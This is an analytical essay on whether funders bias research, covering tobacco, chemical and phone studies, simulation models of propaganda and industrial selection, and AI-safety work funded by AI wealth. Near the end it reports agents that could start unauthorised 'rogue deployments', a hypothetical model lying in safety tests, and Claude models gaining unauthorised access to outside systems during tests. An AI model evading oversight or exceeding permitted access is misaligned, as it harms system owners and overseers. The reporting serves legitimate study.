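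Vom Saal and Hughes were answering a report from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, paid for by the American Plastics Council, which had called the evidence for low-dose effects very weak. In *Bisphenol A* (2006), they complained that the report covered only 19 studies and was published two and a half years after it was written. Vom Saal's own experiments were among those that had found effects, so he was not a neutral judge.

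*Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*, a review that disagreed with them, calls it "naive" to attribute the gap to funding. Companies seeking a regulator's approval must follow standard test protocols, while university scientists look for new mechanisms, often with few animals. Funding source and type of experiment are therefore correlated, and a simple count of results cannot separate their effects. This objection is serious, but it does not show that the companies' studies are right, because standard protocols can miss effects that nobody anticipated when writing them. Small exploratory studies can also raise false alarms.

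The dispute mattered because regulators' decisions depended on which researchers they believed. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* argues that regulators declared bisphenol A safe mainly because of a few industry-funded studies that had followed the approved laboratory procedures. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the daily amount it considers tolerable by a factor of about 20,000. Germany's risk assessment institute disagreed with the authority's reasoning, but the independent researchers' warnings have held up better than the industry's assurances.

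### Mobile phones

*Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) compared 59 experiments that exposed volunteers to the kind of radiation mobile phones emit and measured outcomes such as brain activity, hormone levels and reaction times. Of the 12 studies funded only by the phone industry, 4 reported at least one statistically significant effect, compared with 9 of the 11 funded by public agencies or charities (odds ratio 0.11, confidence interval 0.02 to 0.78).

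The experiments differed between the two groups. Eight of the 11 public or charity studies placed the antenna next to the ear, where people hold a phone, but only 4 of the 12 industry studies did. None of the industry studies tested thinking or memory. The gap remained when Huss and colleagues adjusted for differences in exposure, design and quality, but with so few studies they could adjust for only one difference at a time.

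Industry studies reported fewer positive results than chance alone should have produced. They typically measured 17 or 18 outcomes, and public and charity studies typically measured 10. If phones had no effect and each outcome had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, about 59% of studies with 17 or 18 outcomes and 40% of those with 10 would report at least one effect. The actual figures were 33% for industry studies and 82% for public and charity studies. This comparison is rough, because outcomes measured in the same people tend to be correlated and both groups of studies are small. But it raises the possibility that industry studies left out some positive results, and that the other studies either detected a real effect or were biased towards positive results.

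Huss and colleagues wrote that if public agencies and charities tended to fund researchers with an environmental agenda, those studies might exaggerate the effects of phone radiation. They left out a study funded by a company that sold shields against phone radiation and would have profited from alarm. The 14 studies with both industry and other funding had the best methods overall, and 10 of them reported an effect. Huss and colleagues could not say which kind of funding led to the most accurate results.

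The four comparisons look quite different on a common scale:

| Subject | Finding that suits the industry | Industry-funded or tied studies | Other studies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive smoking | No harm | 94% | 13% | 7 |
| Bisphenol A | No significant effect | 100% | Under 10% (government-funded) | Over 10 |
| Mobile phones | No significant effect | 67% | 18% (public or charity) | 3.7 |
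| Drugs and devices | The product works | Varies by product | Varies by product | 1.27 |

The ratio for drugs is low partly because its maximum possible value is low. If 60% of independent trials favour a product, the ratio could not exceed 1.67 even if every sponsored trial favoured it. The evidence on drugs is also the least likely to reflect one unusual dispute, because it covers many products and companies. Researchers chose to examine the subjects with the three larger ratios because they already suspected the industry.

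### Bias from belief instead of profit

Many AI safety donors feared AI before they owned any AI shares, so the possible bias of charities and committed researchers matters as much here as that of companies. Psychologists have studied this kind of bias in trials of psychotherapy. A psychologist who invented a therapy, or trained in it, usually wants it to do well even if no company profits from it, a preference researchers call allegiance.

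*The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky and colleagues, 1999) examined 29 comparisons of therapies and rated how strongly the researchers favoured each therapy. The correlation between allegiance and results was 0.85, where 1 would mean that the results followed allegiance perfectly. *Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (Munder and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 earlier analyses and found a much weaker average correlation of 0.26. It also found a stronger correlation in analyses by people who already believed in allegiance bias, so the analysts' own beliefs may have affected their results.

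Researchers can form an allegiance because of the evidence. A psychologist may prefer a therapy because she has seen it work, in which case her studies would find good results without any bias. The same is true of AI safety researchers who became worried after studying AI systems.

Cope and Allison (2010) coined the term "white hat bias" for distortion that serves seemingly righteous ends. Their main example was two trials of programs that encouraged young people to drink fewer sugary drinks. Neither trial found a statistically significant effect on average body mass index, although each had some more encouraging results. Of the later papers that cited the trials, 84% exaggerated the evidence from one and 67% exaggerated the evidence from the other. Cope and Allison had received money from food and drink companies, which have an interest in hearing that sugar's critics exaggerate. However,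 readers can check the citations against the trials instead of relying on Cope and Allison's impartiality.

Tobacco research also has funders who are committed to a position. The American Cancer Society and a University of California programme on tobacco-related disease funded Bero's account of the tobacco industry's methods. The account acknowledges that public health groups tend to describe risks in ways that emphasise harm. Those groups were right about tobacco, but a group with the same habit could be wrong about something else.

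A donor who feared AI and later acquired shares in AI companies has two motives, which may bias research in opposite directions. If a study found no difference between this donor's grantees and other researchers, the two biases might have cancelled out. Replacing the donor with someone equally worried who owned no shares would remove only the financial bias.

### Ties between technology companies and researchers

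Studies of technology research have mostly counted financial ties without comparing conclusions. In the earliest of the main studies, the Grey Hoodie Project, Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) for mentions of money from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

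| Computer scientists | Had received grants or awards from the companies | Had any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All with known records | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

"Any financial tie" includes a student internship or a PhD fellowship, which explains why the figure for AI ethics is as high as 97%. The percentages also leave out scientists whose records were unclear. These were 16 of the 49 who had written on AI ethics, so the true share with any tie could be as low as 65%. The companies did not appear to favor ethics researchers. Of the computer scientists who worked on AI in general, 48 of 83 had received company funding, which is also 58%.

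Abdalla and Abdalla also searched the journals *Nature* and *Science* for commentary on AI's effects on society. They found 17 such articles by researchers, 10 of which had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the companies. They did not test whether those 10 were more favorable to the companies than the other seven. They noted that Google had itself used funding as an argument when it questioned critical research by Campaign for Accountability because a competitor, Oracle, had funded the group.

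In the most thorough study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 social media papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had been funded or employed by Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, or who had worked with those companies' staff. They counted only ties within the period for which the journal asks authors to disclose their interests, which is three to five years.

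By that definition, 49% of the papers had ties, but only 20% had ties that a reader could identify from the published article. Even among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. These figures are probably underestimates, because when Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with journal editors' CVs, the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

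Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had industry ties, but almost all authors with six or more of these papers did. About a third of the academic editors also had ties, as did about 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to be named. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that only one paper in five was free of industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones, and they may not.

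Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found signs of a bias in topics. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which directs attention to users rather than the companies' products, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. The pattern resembles the tobacco industry's interest in other indoor pollutants, but the study could not show whether company money changed researchers' interests or went to people who already had those interests. Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention on average in other research, policy documents and the news. This might be because they had good data, since companies control access to their platforms, or because of publicity.

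Two of the study's four authors had small ties to tech companies themselves, which they disclosed. Jevin West had worked on a project with a $50,000 Meta grant but received none of the money, and the university centre to which he and Carl Bergstrom belong had received funding from Microsoft.

Two 2025 studies covered much larger numbers of AI papers in less detail. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots. Of these papers, 28% had at least one author who worked for a company, and by 2024 the share was more than a third. Company authors were most common at the most prestigious conferences. Bosten and Kleinberg count any company job as a conflict of interest but do not argue that it is a problem in itself.

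Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured funding more narrowly, by whether a paper's acknowledgements thanked a company for money. They examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded 4% of the papers from 2016, 11% of those from 2020 and 9% of those from 2022. Among papers published from 2018 to 2022, 12% of company-funded ones became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or charitable funding and 2% of those that named no funder. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another only slightly more than they cited other work.

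Estimates of company funding depend heavily on how it is measured. In language research, Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding in about 11% of papers, less than half the share in which Bosten and Kleinberg found a company employee among the authors. A company that pays its staff to write a paper has funded it, but the staff may not list their employer as a funder.

### What a study of AI safety would need

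None of this research measures the effect of AI safety philanthropy. In the studies of tobacco, drugs, chemicals and phones, the sponsors mostly sold the product being studied. The technology studies concern companies' payments to researchers. None of them examined a foundation that owns shares in AI companies or an employee who donates them. The AI ethics papers that Abdalla and Abdalla counted were largely about fairness, not catastrophic risk.

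A comparison like Barnes and Bero's would need many papers that answer the same question about AI, such as whether a given safety test would catch a model that was hiding its abilities. It would also need enough papers by researchers not funded by AI fortunes, which would be hard to find if most of the field applies to the same few donors. The research team would have to decide how to categorize Coefficient Giving, whose money came mostly from Facebook but whose main donor invested in Anthropic. People who did not know the funder should then classify each paper's conclusions, as two members of Huss and colleagues' team did with the abstracts of the phone studies.

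The number of papers needed to detect a bias depends on its size. A few dozen would be enough to reveal a gap as large as the one in passive smoking research. In drug trials, 76% of one group reached a given conclusion, compared with 60% of the other. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size would require about 130 papers in each group. A small study that found no difference would therefore rule out only a very large bias.

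Even if AI safety papers reached clearly different conclusions depending on who funded them, the difference would not show which group was wrong. Barnes and Bero's counts can serve as error rates only because later research established that passive smoking is harmful. Nobody yet knows how dangerous advanced AI will be, so there is no way to calculate how much weight to give a reassuring or alarming paper from a particular funder.

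Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would come closer to showing cause. A similar study could follow AI safety researchers before and after their first grant from a donor with AI shares. If their conclusions shifted more than those of similar researchers who received no such grant, the money would be a likely reason. But this design would miss industrial selection, which can happen without any researcher changing their conclusions.

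## Mathematical models of funding bias

Philosophers of science have built simulations of small scientific communities that they can run with and without a funder, since nobody can rerun the history of tobacco research without the tobacco companies' money. In these simulations, the funder can lead people to the wrong answer even though nobody fakes a result.

### Scientists, policy makers and a propagandist

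*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) examines whether the tobacco companies' use of science could have misled the public without help from political donations or the popularity of smoking. In the model, scientists compare two options, such as two medical treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is newer and works slightly more often, but the scientists do not know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A.

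Each simulation runs as follows:

1. Every scientist starts with a random level of confidence that B is better.
2. Those who think B is probably better try it on a fixed number of patients. The others use A, which teaches them nothing new.
3. Scientists share their results with their neighbours in a network. In some versions everyone is a neighbour, and in others each scientist has only two.
4. Everyone updates their confidence using the results they have seen.
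5. The rounds continue until all the scientists are more than 99% sure of B, or all of them have given up on it.

The update in step 4 follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose B works 60% of the time if it is better than A and 40% of the time if it is worse. A success is then 1.5 times as likely if B is better (0.6 divided by 0.4). Each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If B's success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, the general rule is:

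new odds = old odds × [(0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε)]^(successes − failures)

The model also has policy makers, who start out doubting B, run no experiments and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results, talks to every policy maker and wants them to prefer A.

### Why small studies help the propagandist

In one version of the model, the propagandist uses biased production, which means paying for honest studies and publishing only the convenient ones. This works because small studies are often wrong by chance. If B works 60% of the time, the probability of exactly s successes among n patients is C(n, s) × 0.6^s × 0.4^(n−s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s patients from n. Adding this up for 0 to 4 successes gives the share of ten-patient studies in which B would work less than half the time, which is about 17%. For 100-patient studies, the share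 is under 2%.

Suppose the propagandist can afford to treat 200 patients. Splitting them into 20 studies of ten would yield about three studies that favour A, perhaps with 4, 4 and 3 successes, for a total of eight more failures than successes. A policy maker who began 50% confident in B and saw only these three studies would end up about 4% confident. All 20 studies would typically contain 120 successes, which would put the odds at about 11 million to 1 in B's favour. If the propagandist had instead run two studies of 100 patients each, they would have had only about a 3% chance of getting a result to publicise.

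Weatherall and colleagues also found in their simulations that a propagandist with a fixed budget always did best by running the smallest possible studies. In the extreme case, the propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the failures.

In the other version, called selective sharing, the propagandist does no research and passes on only those of the scientists' results that favour A. Suppose 20 scientists each try B on ten patients. On average, the results that favour A contain a total of 9.4 more failures than successes, and the propagandist sends all of them to every policy maker. Each scientist whom a policy maker listens to reports, on average, two more successes than failures. A policy maker who listens to fewer than five scientists therefore drifts toward the wrong answer, because it takes five to outweigh the propagandist's 9.4 extra failures.

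More research does not necessarily help. With 40 scientists, the propagandist would have twice as many misleading results to pass on, and listening to five scientists would no longer be enough. Larger studies help much more. With 100 patients per study, the 20 scientists would give the propagandist fewer than two net failures a round, while each scientist would report about 20 net successes.

Weatherall and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings and averaged the results of those in which the scientists reached the right answer. In many cases the policy makers still became almost certain of the wrong answer. A long scientific debate could make this worse by giving the propagandist more time, although earlier models had found that slow agreement helps scientists avoid settling on a mistake. Selective sharing was often more effective than biased production. It also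 costs much less and is harder to detect, because it leaves the scientific literature unbiased.

A well-meaning journalist can have a similar but milder effect. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round, much as US regulators required broadcasters to balance controversial subjects from 1949 to 1987. With ten-patient studies and a 60% success rate, the journalist's two results together contain about 1.1 more successes than failures on average, compared with 4 for two results picked at random, so policy makers would learn about a quarter as fast. In the simulations, policy makers still moved toward the truth, but "fair" reporting never helped them and often slowed them down.

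The policy makers in this model naively treat the propagandist's studies as though nobody had selected them. Someone who knew about the selection would ask how many other studies there were. Weatherall and colleagues accept that people could adjust for this, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

### How a funder can change a field without changing anyone's mind

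*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) bases its model on the history of drugs for irregular heartbeat. In the late 1970s, the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown warned that these drugs could kill, and researchers around him judged them by whether patients survived. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years. Drug companies funded the second group. When Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views did not change, kept his funding and became influential.

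A large trial showed in 1989 that the drugs increased deaths. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Many researchers with industry funding helped lead that trial, which suggests they were honest.

In the model, 20 researchers compare a harmful drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it. Each researcher has a fixed method, and some methods make the drug look better than it is. The company pays for extra experiments by anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set amount. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. The chance of being copied is proportional to the number of experiments a researcher runs.

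A simplified calculation shows how powerful this can be. Suppose there are only two methods, all 20 researchers run 75 experiments a round, and five of them use the method that flatters the drug. The company then pays for extra experiments by those five and by any newcomer who copies them. Over time one method replaces the other:

| Extra experiments per favoured researcher | Newcomers who learn the favoured method at first | Chance that it eventually takes over |
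|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | About 30% | About 68% |
| 100 | About 44% | About 98% |

In this calculation, no researcher changes method or responds to the money. The company only affects who trains the next generation. In Holman and Bruner's full simulations, even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the right answer. When all researchers used equally good methods, the company had nobody to favour, so the funding did no harm.

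Public funding made the bias worse when a government agency gave it to the most productive researchers, because the agency tended to choose those whose productivity the company had paid for. Public funding improved the results only if the agency ignored company-funded work when judging applicants. Governments that now fund AI safety research could make the same mistake if they choose groups for output that private donors paid for.

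One objection is that the simulated company knows in advance which methods will suit it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, expected the effect to weaken if the company had to learn this by trial and error. They simulated 100 scientists and a company that learned from the results of those it funded. When the scientists' methods differed enough, the company could still push them to the wrong conclusion. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random reduced the effect, and when this random funder was the only one, every simulation they plotted ended in agreement on the truth. They suggest exploring lotteries among proposals that pass a quality check, but want more modelling before anyone commits to the idea.

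### The same mathematics applies to a sincere donor

These equations don't include profit. The company in Holman and Bruner's model funds anyone whose method makes a drug look good enough. A donor who funds anyone sufficiently worried about AI would produce the same figures as in the table, with worried researchers in place of those who favoured the drug. The field would become more worried than the evidence alone would have made it, even if the donor sincerely wanted the truth and every researcher reported exactly what they found. A company that funded only unworried researchers would produce the opposite bias. Donors who wanted researchers to be both worried about AI and willing to work with AI companies would make both traits more common.

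According to the model, the drug company did harm because the methods it favoured were worse. A donor who favoured more accurate methods would bring the field to the truth faster by the same process. For heart drugs, a trial that counted deaths eventually showed whose methods were better. Nobody has a comparable test for predictions of an AI catastrophe, so the growth of worried groups could reflect a donor's prejudice or good judgement.

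### How true research can distract

*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) uses a different kind of model to explain how a company can benefit from accurate research about something other than its product. Its main example is Coca-Cola's funding of research on exercise. Suppose a person is 60% confident that sugary drinks cause obesity and 40% confident that inactivity does. Learning that obesity is rising makes the person more confident in both causes, with confidence in sugary drinks rising to 77%. If research then proves that inactivity is a cause, confidence in sugary drinks falls back to 63%. This effect, which statisticians call explaining away, occurs because inactivity now accounts for some of the rise, leaving less need to blame the drinks.

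This reasoning is sound, but it can mislead people who hear much more about one cause than the other.

Explaining away requires a harm that has already happened. In this model, if obesity had not risen, learning about inactivity would not change anyone's opinion of sugary drinks. AI has not caused a catastrophe, so research on pandemics or nuclear war cannot explain one away, though it could still compete with AI for money and attention. But explaining away could apply to behaviour that researchers have already seen. If an AI model lies during a safety test, sound research showing that badly worded tests encourage lying would make a lasting tendency to deceive seem less likely.

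Two other forms of distraction apply better to AI catastrophe. One is to promote a remedy, as tobacco companies did with filters. O'Connor and Freeborn note that this usually requires exaggeration, because a company whose remedy worked would not need propaganda. An AI company could similarly overstate how well its safety techniques work.

The other is to emphasise the costs of regulation. In one of their examples, a policy has an 80% chance of a benefit worth 1 point and a 50% chance of a harm worth −1 point, so its expected value is 0.3. If new research raises the chance of harm to 90%, the expected value falls to −0.1, and the policy no longer looks worthwhile. Even if the research is correct, a funder who pays only for studies of the harm can make a good policy look bad.

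### What the models leave out

These results all depend on numbers the modellers chose. Weatherall and colleagues mostly simulated 4 to 50 scientists, and the propagandist had little influence when one treatment was much better than the other or the studies were large. They say their model shows how propaganda could work, and they rely on historians for evidence that it did. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, researchers often reached the wrong answer without company funding if their methods differed enough, so a mistaken consensus is not in itself evidence of a funder's influence.

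The models also simplify what scientists disagree about. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates scientists weighing two theories of burning, the modern oxygen theory and an older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Half the scientists mainly measure the gas that a burning material absorbs, and half mainly measure its change in weight. When they share only their predictions under each theory, one group favours phlogiston and the other oxygen. When they also share how strongly they favour each theory, both groups settle on oxygen. The model doesn't include a funder, but it suggests that AI safety groups could exchange test results for years and still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

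Perhaps the most important omission is control over access. Every simulated scientist can test treatment B at will, but technology companies own what outsiders want to study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) describe a project in which Meta is giving four laboratories data about teenage users but does not let them request the specific content the teenagers saw. During an earlier project on the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling the public. The measures reduced that content while the researchers were studying its effects. AI companies have similar power over outside tests of their unreleased models.

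### What each mechanism would leave visible in AI safety

If one of these mechanisms were at work in AI safety research, it should leave signs that outsiders could look for. Each sign could also have an innocent cause:

| Mechanism | Visible sign | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Biased production | Many small studies that nearly all agree | The effect is so strong that small studies rarely miss it |
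| Selective sharing | Publicity that cites one side of a mixed literature | Publicists choose the most striking results |
| Industrial selection | Groups with one outlook grow and train most newcomers, while individuals' views stay the same | Those groups do better work |
| Distraction | Much sound research on side questions and little on the funder's product | The side questions are easier to study |
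| Control of access | Outsiders mostly study what companies choose to show them | Companies are protecting security or privacy |

The first sign can reveal missing results even when the funder is right. Suppose treatment B is worse than A and works only 40% of the time. If ten honest studies each tested B on ten patients, the chance that all ten would find it working less than half the time is only about 1%, because the results of small studies often differ by chance. With 100 patients in each study, that chance rises to about 76%. A series of small AI safety experiments that all reached the same conclusion, alarming or reassuring, would therefore suggest that somebody had left results out. The test works only for studies of the same question and for modest effects, because even small studies will agree if, for example, an AI model fails a safety test 95% of the time.

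Industrial selection would probably show up as a concentration of money and influence. In a 2026 study of social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each company had funded or worked with each author. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Some journal editors with industry ties also handled papers by their own recent co-authors, which no editor without such ties did. But the companies may simply have approached researchers who were already prominent.

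The best evidence of how AI safety donors choose researchers would be what happens to those who change their minds. Winkle lost his contracts after finding a danger in drugs his funders sold. Donors who drop AI safety groups when their findings become inconvenient are selecting for conclusions. If they keep funding those groups, they are more likely to be choosing researchers for the quality of their work.

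## What AI safety research paid for by AI wealth has concluded

Several projects since 2022 have produced results clear enough to compare with two predictions about donor influence, although nobody has collected these results systematically. If donors who fear AI were paying for alarming findings, the research they fund should mostly conclude that AI is more dangerous, or closer, than other people think. If holders of AI shares were paying for reassuring findings, the research should mostly conclude that AI companies have the danger under control.

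### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, conceded that entrants "could reasonably doubt" whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject would admit a mistake. The fund's founder also had a financial stake in AI, since his companies had bought Anthropic shares that year.

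Beckstead published his own estimates for people to attack. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as cheap AI that can do any job a human can, and gave it a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and 60% by 2100. If it arrived by 2070, he saw a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or lose most of its potential. The prizes were the same whether an essay moved these numbers up or down:

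| Estimate | Starting point | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The thresholds favoured sceptics, the opposite of what a fund that wanted to buy alarm would have chosen. An essay had to divide the odds of catastrophe by about 2.3 to lower the estimate from 15% to 7%, but multiply them by about 3.1 to raise it to 35%. For the $1.5 million prize, it had to divide the odds by 5.7 or multiply them by 17, so a sceptic could win with much weaker evidence than a pessimist.

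The fund kept the final decision but planned to have superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, check some of its verdicts. If they thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the large prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. FTX collapsed in November, a month before the deadline, so nobody found out how the fund would have treated a strong sceptical essay. Beckstead wrote afterwards that the fund was very unlikely to pay anyone.

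Beckstead's explanation for his estimates is less encouraging than the prizes. He relied heavily on reports from Open Philanthropy, including Carlsmith's analysis of the danger, because he admired them and knew them well. The field's new large donor had therefore taken much of its reasoning from the existing one, so a mistake in those reports could have misdirected both donors' money.

Open Philanthropy revived the contest in March 2023 with much smaller prizes, asking how likely AGI was by 2043 and how likely a catastrophe was if AGI arrived by 2070 (Open Philanthropy 2023). Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records the $225,000 in prizes, so the money came from its founders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. As the main charitable funder of work on AI catastrophe, Open Philanthropy had a reason to prefer essays that found the danger large. Moskovitz also held shares in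 Anthropic then, which gave him a financial reason to prefer essays that found it small.

There were 135 entries. The titles of the six winners, listed by Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, mostly show which way they argued:

| Prize | Essay | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | *AGI and the EMH* | Later AI: financial markets do not expect it within 30 years |
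| $50,000 | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* | Lower risk: rejects an argument that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its makers' control |
| $37,500 | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* | Lower risk: AI is unlikely to fake agreement with its makers' goals |
| $37,500 | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* | Not clear from the title |
| $25,000 | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* | Lower risk, for AI trained to copy people |
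| $25,000 | *'Dissolving' AI Risk* | Not clear from the title |

At least four of the six winning entries, which received 72% of the prize money, argued that AI poses less risk or will arrive later. The Council for Tobacco Research would very likely not have given its top prizes to the best arguments that cigarettes were deadlier than its members thought.

But the contest is weaker evidence than this comparison implies. The judges had asked for challenges to their own views, so they were likely to reward sceptics. Schukraft wrote that the judges disagreed with some of the winners' conclusions and that other judges might reasonably have chosen differently. The judges' estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%, and the winning essays changed them little.

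The prizes were also a small expense. Together with a separate $75,000 award described below, they cost $300,000, less than 0.2% of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in 2024. We would learn more if we knew whether any of the essays changed a grant. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI has since risen steeply, but AI has also advanced rapidly, which would have been a reason to spend more even if the judges had found the sceptics fairly persuasive.

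The result also does little to answer critics who think the funding produces reassuring findings, because an AI company would welcome the conclusion that its models are unlikely to deceive anyone. Neither contest covered whether governments should restrict the companies, which is the question those critics expect funded researchers to avoid.

### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance of human extinction and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

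Open Philanthropy did not pay for the tournament, but in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, it recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. The institute published the results in 2023, including the superforecasters' estimates, even though it then depended partly on a funder whose view of AI they thought far too gloomy. Open Philanthropy then gave the institute the $75,000 award, and Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

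This is better evidence than the essay contest, because nobody had asked the superforecasters to be sceptical. But it doesn't show whether money raised the experts' estimates, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers, and experts may know things that superforecasters don't.

The results also don't show that the superforecasters were right. They made their estimates before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. But someone can expect very capable AI soon and still think extinction is unlikely.

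### Does AI make programmers faster?

METR is only a partial test of how AI wealth affects research, because only some of its funding comes from that wealth. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for evaluating companies' models, though the companies give it access to the models and let it use them for free.

In 2025 METR tested whether AI helped 16 experienced programmers work on their own open-source projects. METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task, according to Willison, a programmer and blogger. Almost anyone with a stake in the answer would have wanted AI to help. Shareholders want a useful product. Donors who fear AI often worry that it will speed up its own development, so a large speedup would support their case too.

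METR found that programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, though the uncertainty was large, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer. Both the programmers and outside experts had expected AI to speed up the work. Neither the alarm claim nor the reassurance claim would have predicted the result METR published.

The finding that AI slowed programmers down is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and the new ones about 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect.

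METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because some programmers had refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. In a hypothetical example, AI saves 5% of the time on seven equally long tasks and 50% on three others. If a programmer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a 5% saving, although the average over all ten is 18.5%.

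METR published the raw figures and attributed the small effect to problems that would have weakened any such trial, though a suspicious reader might notice that this explanation suits people who think AI is powerful. It also admitted that it had caused one problem itself by cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some participants.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's confidential data to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported. This does not contradict the 2025 trial, which timed individual programmers on single tasks with much older tools.

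Readers can check the trial but not the assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That may well be true, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement on a question where both a worried donor and an Anthropic shareholder might like to hear that progress is fast.

### What four companies let METR see

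METR's most ambitious project so far was a study of the AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that companies use internally. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies monitored them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission).

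METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months. The result was presumably more alarming than the companies would have liked and less alarming than campaigners for a pause wanted. It fits the description "powerful but manageable", as one would expect if financial interest had shaped it, but that description could also have been accurate for AI in early 2026.

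The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But they could remove confidential information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have left the project without the public finding out. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected these terms and some of its judgements. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

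Leaving out a claim that cannot be defended is ordinary caution, but METR was more worried about offending the companies than about offending anyone on the other side, so its caution would tend to remove criticism of the companies. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and few evaluators would have disclosed this much about how they reached theirs.

This pressure comes from METR's need for access to models, and it would remain even if none of METR's funders held AI shares. Of the 15 model evaluations on METR's list, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Outsiders can download those models and test them without permission, which they cannot do with an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

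### When companies report their own models' misbehaviour

AI companies have published many unflattering results about their own models. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had been told they were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents.

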